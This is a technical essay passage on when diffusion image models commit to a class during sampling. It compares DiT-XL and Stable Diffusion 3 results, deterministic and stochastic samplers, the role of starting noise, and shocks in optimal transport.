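For Stable Diffusion 3, both gaps were largest close to $t = 1$, the noisy end, and the class errors also jumped there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the need for the label and the need for distant patches arise together. They do not estimate how wide either window is or settle how the width changes with system size.

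### Why the tests on DiT-XL disagree

The values 0.4 and 0.5 differ mostly because Zhang and colleagues identify each short interval by its lower end. The best interval, at 0.4, extends up to 0.5, where the class errors jump. This is expected if samples commit to a class near that noise level. Below $t \approx 0.4$, the sampler keeps the class it has already chosen even without a class label, while a sample given the label only at much higher noise can still drift away from that class. The test locates the best interval only roughly, since it moved the interval in steps of 0.1. The best interval for full attention is consistent with the same noise level, but it covers a ninefold range of noise and would fit several other levels.

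The score gaps are an exception, because they peak at a noise level nearly five times lower than the noise level where class errors jump. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency, with DiT-XL still using the label and distant patches after the class is settled, when it no longer needs either.

With an exact score, the label would stop mattering, because the gap between the conditional and unconditional scores follows the fall in class entropy. For two clusters that separate at σ = 3.4, the gap at σ = 0.7 would be only about 2% of its maximum. The peak in DiT-XL must therefore have another cause. The candidates are undecided breeds and network errors, as for low-noise guidance in EDM2.

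However, "unnecessary" is too strong. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the guidance interval with the best FID for a 512-pixel version of the same model includes the peak of the gap. At that level the label improves the images even though it rarely changes their class. ResNet-50 can't detect this improvement because it only identifies the class. Zhang and colleagues also computed FID, but they used 500 images per interval and compared them with images that always had the label. That comparison is suited to finding the interval that does the least damage.

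The score gap measures how much the label changes a single prediction for a sample that is already following the label, while the interval tests measure whether the label can still change the outcome for a sample that has developed without it. The size of the score gap therefore doesn't show whether the label can still change the class, since a small change in the prediction can decide the class at the right moment and a large one can have no effect on it after the sample has committed.

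A large attention gap shows that the trained network relies on its long-range connections at that noise level, but not that distant patches contain information that the nearby ones lack, which is what conditional mutual information measures. With $r = 3$, information can still cross DiT-XL's grid of 16 × 16 patches in five attention layers, and the network has many more than five. A network trained from the start with short-range attention might therefore do without the long-range connections.

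### Do stronger models commit at higher noise?

Class errors in Stable Diffusion 3 jump close to $t = 1$, compared with 0.5 in DiT-XL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion 3, the better model, recovers the class from noisier images. They predict that stronger models have their critical window at larger $t$, but leave testing this to future work.

Most of the apparent shift could come from the time scale. Stable Diffusion 3 mixes image and noise in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$, so σ = $t/(1-t)$. At $t = 0.9$ its noise level is 9, and DiT-XL's is 59. If Stable Diffusion 3 committed at the same noise level as DiT-XL, σ = 3.4, the jump would already appear at $t = 0.77$.

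Doubling the width of an image also roughly doubles the noise level at which classes separate, as the ImageNet pictures of Biroli and colleagues illustrate. That would put the jump at σ ≈ 6.8, or $t = 0.87$. Both models generate a compressed code, with 16 numbers per position in Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 in DiT-XL. If the extra 12 carried as much evidence about the class as the first four, the noise level would double again, to σ ≈ 14 and $t = 0.93$. This is a rough upper estimate, but it puts the jump close to the noisy end without assuming that either model is stronger.

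The range of possible outputs also differs between the models. Without a label, DiT-XL turns a noisy golden retriever into something from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while Stable Diffusion 3 without a prompt can produce images from a much broader collection. The two models' score gaps may not be in the same units either. Stable Diffusion 3's network predicts the difference between noise and image, and the gap between its raw prompted and unprompted predictions does not vanish in pure noise, whereas the gap between true scores does.

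The prediction also faces a theoretical objection. The noise level at which an exact model commits depends only on the data and the sampler. A weak model may miss that level, but improving the model should only bring its commitment level closer to the exact value. In Causin and Marta's Fashion-MNIST experiments, the narrowest networks missed the split, while the wider ones came close to the exact σ, some above it and some below. A weak model can thus have a lower critical level, as Zhang and colleagues expect, but improving the model does not keep raising that level.

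The EDM2 family is a better test, because its models differ greatly in size but share their data, resolution and code. The guidance intervals that give these models their best FD-DINOv2 have nearly the same upper limit, which is evidence against the prediction, but this limit is only an indirect sign of commitment. A direct test would be to run the noising and denoising experiment on EDM2 models of several sizes and compare the σ at which the class errors jump.

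## Deterministic samplers and the effect of the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise alone determines the finished image, so reruns from a saved sample always give the same result. One could therefore object that nothing is decided during such a run. This objection matters in practice because many current text-to-image models sample this way, as did the EDM2 models in the guidance experiments.

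The objection is partly right, as the example with two data points at +1 and −1 shows. Paths on a line cannot cross, so each run keeps its rank among all runs, and we can use that rank to trace it without solving the sampler's equation. A run that starts at σ = 100 from $x = 1$, a tiny offset compared with the noise, has about 50.4% of runs below it at the start and at every later noise level. It reaches $x ≈ 0.017$ at σ = 1, 0.037 at σ = 0.5 and 0.28 at σ = 0.3, where the denoiser outputs are 0.017, 0.15 and 0.996 respectively.

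The starting noise determined that this run would end at +1, but the denoiser output barely reflects this until σ is well below 1. If we had switched to the stochastic sampler at σ = 1, only 50.8% of reruns would have ended at +1.

### The noised distribution

Biroli and colleagues argue that their criteria for speciation and collapse depend only on the distribution of noised data, which is the same for deterministic and stochastic samplers. The same is true of the density peaks that Causin and Marta study, but not of the drift thresholds.

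If this reply is right, classes become distinguishable at the same σ whichever sampler one uses, and the forward-backward test can check this. In the two-point model, a noised copy of +1 lies at $1 + \sigma z$. The deterministic sampler returns it to +1 exactly when that value is positive, which has probability Φ(1/σ). The agreement is 63% at σ = 3, 84% at σ = 1 and 94% at σ = 0.65, compared with 55%, 78% and 91% for the stochastic sampler. Agreement rises gradually over the same range of σ for both samplers, so the window appears with both in this test.

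However, the reply applies to a population of noisy samples, giving the noise level at which an observer could guess a sample's class. The objection was about a single run, whose class never changes.

### Pushing a run off course

The window for a single run could instead be the interval in which neighbouring paths separate, so that a small perturbation changes the class. *Meltdown* (2026) uses this idea to explain how tiny differences in the input can lead a 3D shape generator to different outcomes. Paths that are close together before the critical time can diverge exponentially after it.

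Separation alone does not define an interval, because paths on the border between two classes keep diverging as the noise falls. Sarkar (2026) estimates in *Score Shocks* that errors near the border grow by a factor of about $e^{\mathrm{SNR}/2}$. For the two data points, this factor is 1.6 at σ = 1, 7 at σ = 0.5 and 260 at σ = 0.3. But the border region, whose half-width is σ² here, contains 48% of samples at σ = 1, 6% at σ = 0.5 and 0.1% at σ = 0.3. An average over samples is therefore more informative, and Stančević and Ambrogioni propose the expected divergence of the sampler's vector field, which is negative when paths draw together on average.

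A more direct test is to push every sample once towards +1 and count how many change sign. The result depends on whether the push scales with the noise or has a fixed size.

| σ at the push | Push of 0.1σ, deterministic | Push of 0.1σ, stochastic | Push of 0.1, deterministic | Push of 0.1, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
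| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

When the size of the push scales with the noise, the deterministic sampler's window has no upper noise limit. An early push changes the outcome at least as often as a later one because its effect persists through sampling. With the stochastic sampler, the effect of an early push fades, and the outcome is most sensitive to pushes at intermediate noise.

A push of fixed size has a critical window under both samplers. Under the deterministic sampler, its effect is proportional to the noised density at the origin, which peaks at σ = 1 and stays above half its peak from σ ≈ 3.1 to 0.52, a sixfold range. A fixed-size push is the more relevant case for guidance, because guidance adds a displacement of $0.01\,(w-1)\,[D(x\mid c) - D(x)]$ as σ falls by one per cent, and the bracket equals 1 at every noise level for samples near the border. A prompt can therefore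 have a critical window under a deterministic sampler even though the starting noise would determine the result without intervention.

### Starting noise in trained models

For a stochastic sampler, the starting noise should matter very little. In the two-point model, a start at σ = 100 explains about one ten-thousandth of the variance of the final sign. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) found the same in portrait models. It generated faces with two networks trained on different pictures and compared the images by cosine similarity over 100 trials. The similarity was 0.91 when both runs received the same fresh noise at each of the 250 steps, and 0.02 when they received different fresh noise. Changing only the starting noise lowered the similarity from 0.93 to 0.89.

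They then replaced the fresh noise in one fifth of the run at a time. The final face changed least when they replaced the first or last fifth, which is consistent with a critical window in the middle of the run. But the similarity score compares whole faces rather than classes, and the fifths have equal numbers of steps but do not cover equal ratios of noise. Two networks, each trained on only 500 butterfly pictures, did not show the reduced sensitivity in the first fifth.

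In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise is the only source of randomness. In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of this noise matters in four large text-to-image models: FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They split the noise into a coarse part, for most models the averages over blocks of 2 × 2 positions, and a fine remainder. They then redrew one part, kept the other part and the prompt fixed, and ran the 50 steps again. To remove the prompt's contribution, they subtracted the average over seeds, the numbers that select the starting noise.

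When the fine noise was replaced, the early denoiser outputs (σ = 99 to 9) kept a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 with the originals. When the coarse noise was replaced, the similarity was within 0.04 of zero, so the coarse part of the noise determines the composition.

Duan and colleagues also recorded when the denoiser output begins to resemble the finished image at each scale. The table gives the σ, converted from their time variable, at which the cosine similarity reaches 0.5.

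| Scale (cycles per image) | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 76 | 23 | above 99 |
| 4 to 8 | 76 | 47 | 47 |
| 8 to 16 | 36 | 23 | 27 |
| 16 to 32 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| above 32 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

A band counts as "decided" when its agreement is high and later steps no longer lower it. The starting noise had already fixed the result, so the table shows when the result becomes visible. This happens over at least a tenfold range of noise levels, from large shapes to fine detail.

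Over 146 measurements, the noise level σ at which the similarity reaches 0.7 is about $10\,V^{0.44}$, where $V$ is the variance between seeds in a band. This is close to the predicted square-root law. Duan and colleagues relate this to the speciation criterion of Biroli and colleagues. But the square-root law also holds for Gaussian data, which have no classes, and without guidance a Gaussian model predicts the coarse part of the denoiser output well. The measurements therefore support a coarse-to-fine order, but not the claim that the density splits.

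With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image only if the number of steps stays the same. On FLUX.1-dev, a four-step image differed more from the 50-step image made from the same noise (0.62 on a standard measure of perceptual difference) than an image from another seed did (0.58). When Duan and colleagues gave few-step samplers the state of the 50-step run near σ = 9, the distance fell by 25–52%, depending on the model and the number of steps. Step errors made above that noise level evidently persist to the end, which is consistent with the deterministic columns for early pushes.

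### Layout, objects and the prompt

The prompt also affects the result, some features more than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested five text-to-image models with prompts such as "a photo of twelve" followed by the name of an object. They kept the starting noise and changed only the number. When they asked for two to eight objects, the larger number produced more objects in 80–99% of the pairs whose counts differed, so the prompt can override the starting noise for small groups.

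In a test of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 64 object types, the number word in the prompt no longer controlled the count for larger groups. Between 12 and 30 objects, the larger number produced more objects in only half of the image pairs whose counts differed. The layout hardly depended on the number. Thumbnails of two images correlated at 0.70 when they shared the same starting noise but had different numbers in the prompt, and at only 0.10 when the starting noise differed.

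For a large group, the coarse noise fixes where the objects go but not how many there are. Yue and Vance redrew all noise finer than an eighth of the image, which is 98% of the noise variance. This preserved the layout as well as changing the number did (a similarity of 0.74), but it moved the count about two-thirds as far.

Yue and Vance swapped the number word in the prompt for another during a few steps at a time to find out when it affects the image. In this push test on a deterministic sampler, swapping in a small number changed the count only near the start of the run, above σ ≈ 10 for this model. They also replaced the start of the run with a grid of the requested number of objects, noised to σ = 10. People counted the right number in 59% of those images, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number.

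Earlier tests measured how much the seed affects whether a model follows its prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) compared five seeds of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 480 prompts for four objects each. A vision-language model judged 38.3% of the images correct for the best seed and 17.5% for the worst. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a classifier identified with 99.99% accuracy which of 1,024 seeds had produced an image. The seed therefore leaves a recognisable trace in the image, though not necessarily in the layout or the objects.

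### A shock in optimal transport

If the starting noise determines the class, how early could one identify the class from a deterministic path? In *Some remarks on the connection between generative diffusion and optimal transport*, Biroli and Mézard (2026) compared three ways of turning noise into data.

Diffusion and flow matching both pair each clean sample with random noise. Flow matching mixes the two in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$ and trains a network to predict the average velocity from data to noise. Many of the straight lines joining samples to their noise cross, so the averaged paths are curved. With optimal transport, the pairs are those that minimise the total squared distance, and each sample then travels in a straight line.

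For the two Gaussian clusters at $\pm\mu\sqrt d$ with standard deviation $s$, the density in both diffusion and flow matching splits into two peaks at the noise level $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu^2 d - s^2}$. The two methods differ only in when they reach that level. Flow matching reaches it within about the first $1/(\mu\sqrt d)$ of the run.

Optimal transport behaves differently. Along the line between the centres, it keeps the order of the samples, as the deterministic sampler did for two points. Almost no data lie halfway between the clusters, so two starting values on either side of zero must end far apart. Near zero, the map from noise to data stretches distances by a factor of

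$$s\,e^{\mu^2 d/2s^2}.$$

The density at the centre halves after a fraction of the run roughly equal to the inverse of this factor. With centres at ±2.2 and $s = 0.6$, the factor is 498, so the halving takes about 0.2% of the run. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = s = 1$, the factor is $e^{5000}$.

Biroli and Mézard call this a shock. In a gas, a shock is a thin layer across which the speed and pressure jump, formed when fast gas catches up with slower gas. Here the velocity jumps at zero, so from the first instant a sample just to the right moves toward the positive cluster and one just to the left moves toward the negative cluster.

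Sarkar shows that for variance-exploding noise in one dimension, the score obeys the viscous Burgers equation, a standard model of shocks. Viscosity, or internal friction, gives a shock in a gas a finite thickness. Noise similarly smooths the jump in the score between two tight clusters into a tanh curve of width $\sigma^2/(\mu\sqrt d)$. At $\sigma = \mu\sqrt d$, this width equals the noise level, so there is no jump. The transition sharpens as $\sigma$ falls, but by then few samples remain in it.

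Biroli and Mézard describe the same effect using a temperature $T$, which sets how much randomness optimal transport is allowed when pairing noise with data. Diffusion pairs clean and noised samples in exactly this way at each noise level, with $T = \sigma^2$ in variance-exploding coordinates. In variance-preserving coordinates, $T$ is about √d at speciation, which is also the temperature needed to smooth the shock.

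The rounding comes from the random pairing of data and noise, not from fresh noise in the sampler, so it also occurs in deterministic runs. In this model, all three deterministic routes take a given starting point to the same endpoint, because each preserves order along the line between the centres. The routes differ only in when the paths separate. For real images, they generally end in different places.

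The comparison also shows a weakness in dating speciation by counting peaks. With centres at ±2.2, the optimal-transport density already has a dip midway between them after about two ten-billionths of the run, but the dip is only five parts in 100 million deep. Biroli and Mézard therefore date speciation by when the middle empties.

### Commitment with and without sampling noise

Noised classes become distinguishable at the same noise level for deterministic and stochastic samplers, and in the two-point model the forward-backward test gives nearly the same window for both. With either sampler, guidance or a change of prompt can no longer switch the class once σ is low enough. These results do not depend on adding fresh noise during sampling.

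Commitment can be defined by whether reruns from the same noisy sample end in the same class. This definition needs a stochastic sampler, because only then can chance during the run decide the class. In a deterministic run, class entropy still falls in the same way, but it measures an observer's uncertainty about which class a noised sample came from, not uncertainty about where the run will end.

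Likewise, the starting noise is irrelevant only when sampling is stochastic. In a deterministic run, an early disturbance can still change the final image, so the noise level above which interventions stop mattering depends on their size relative to the noise.
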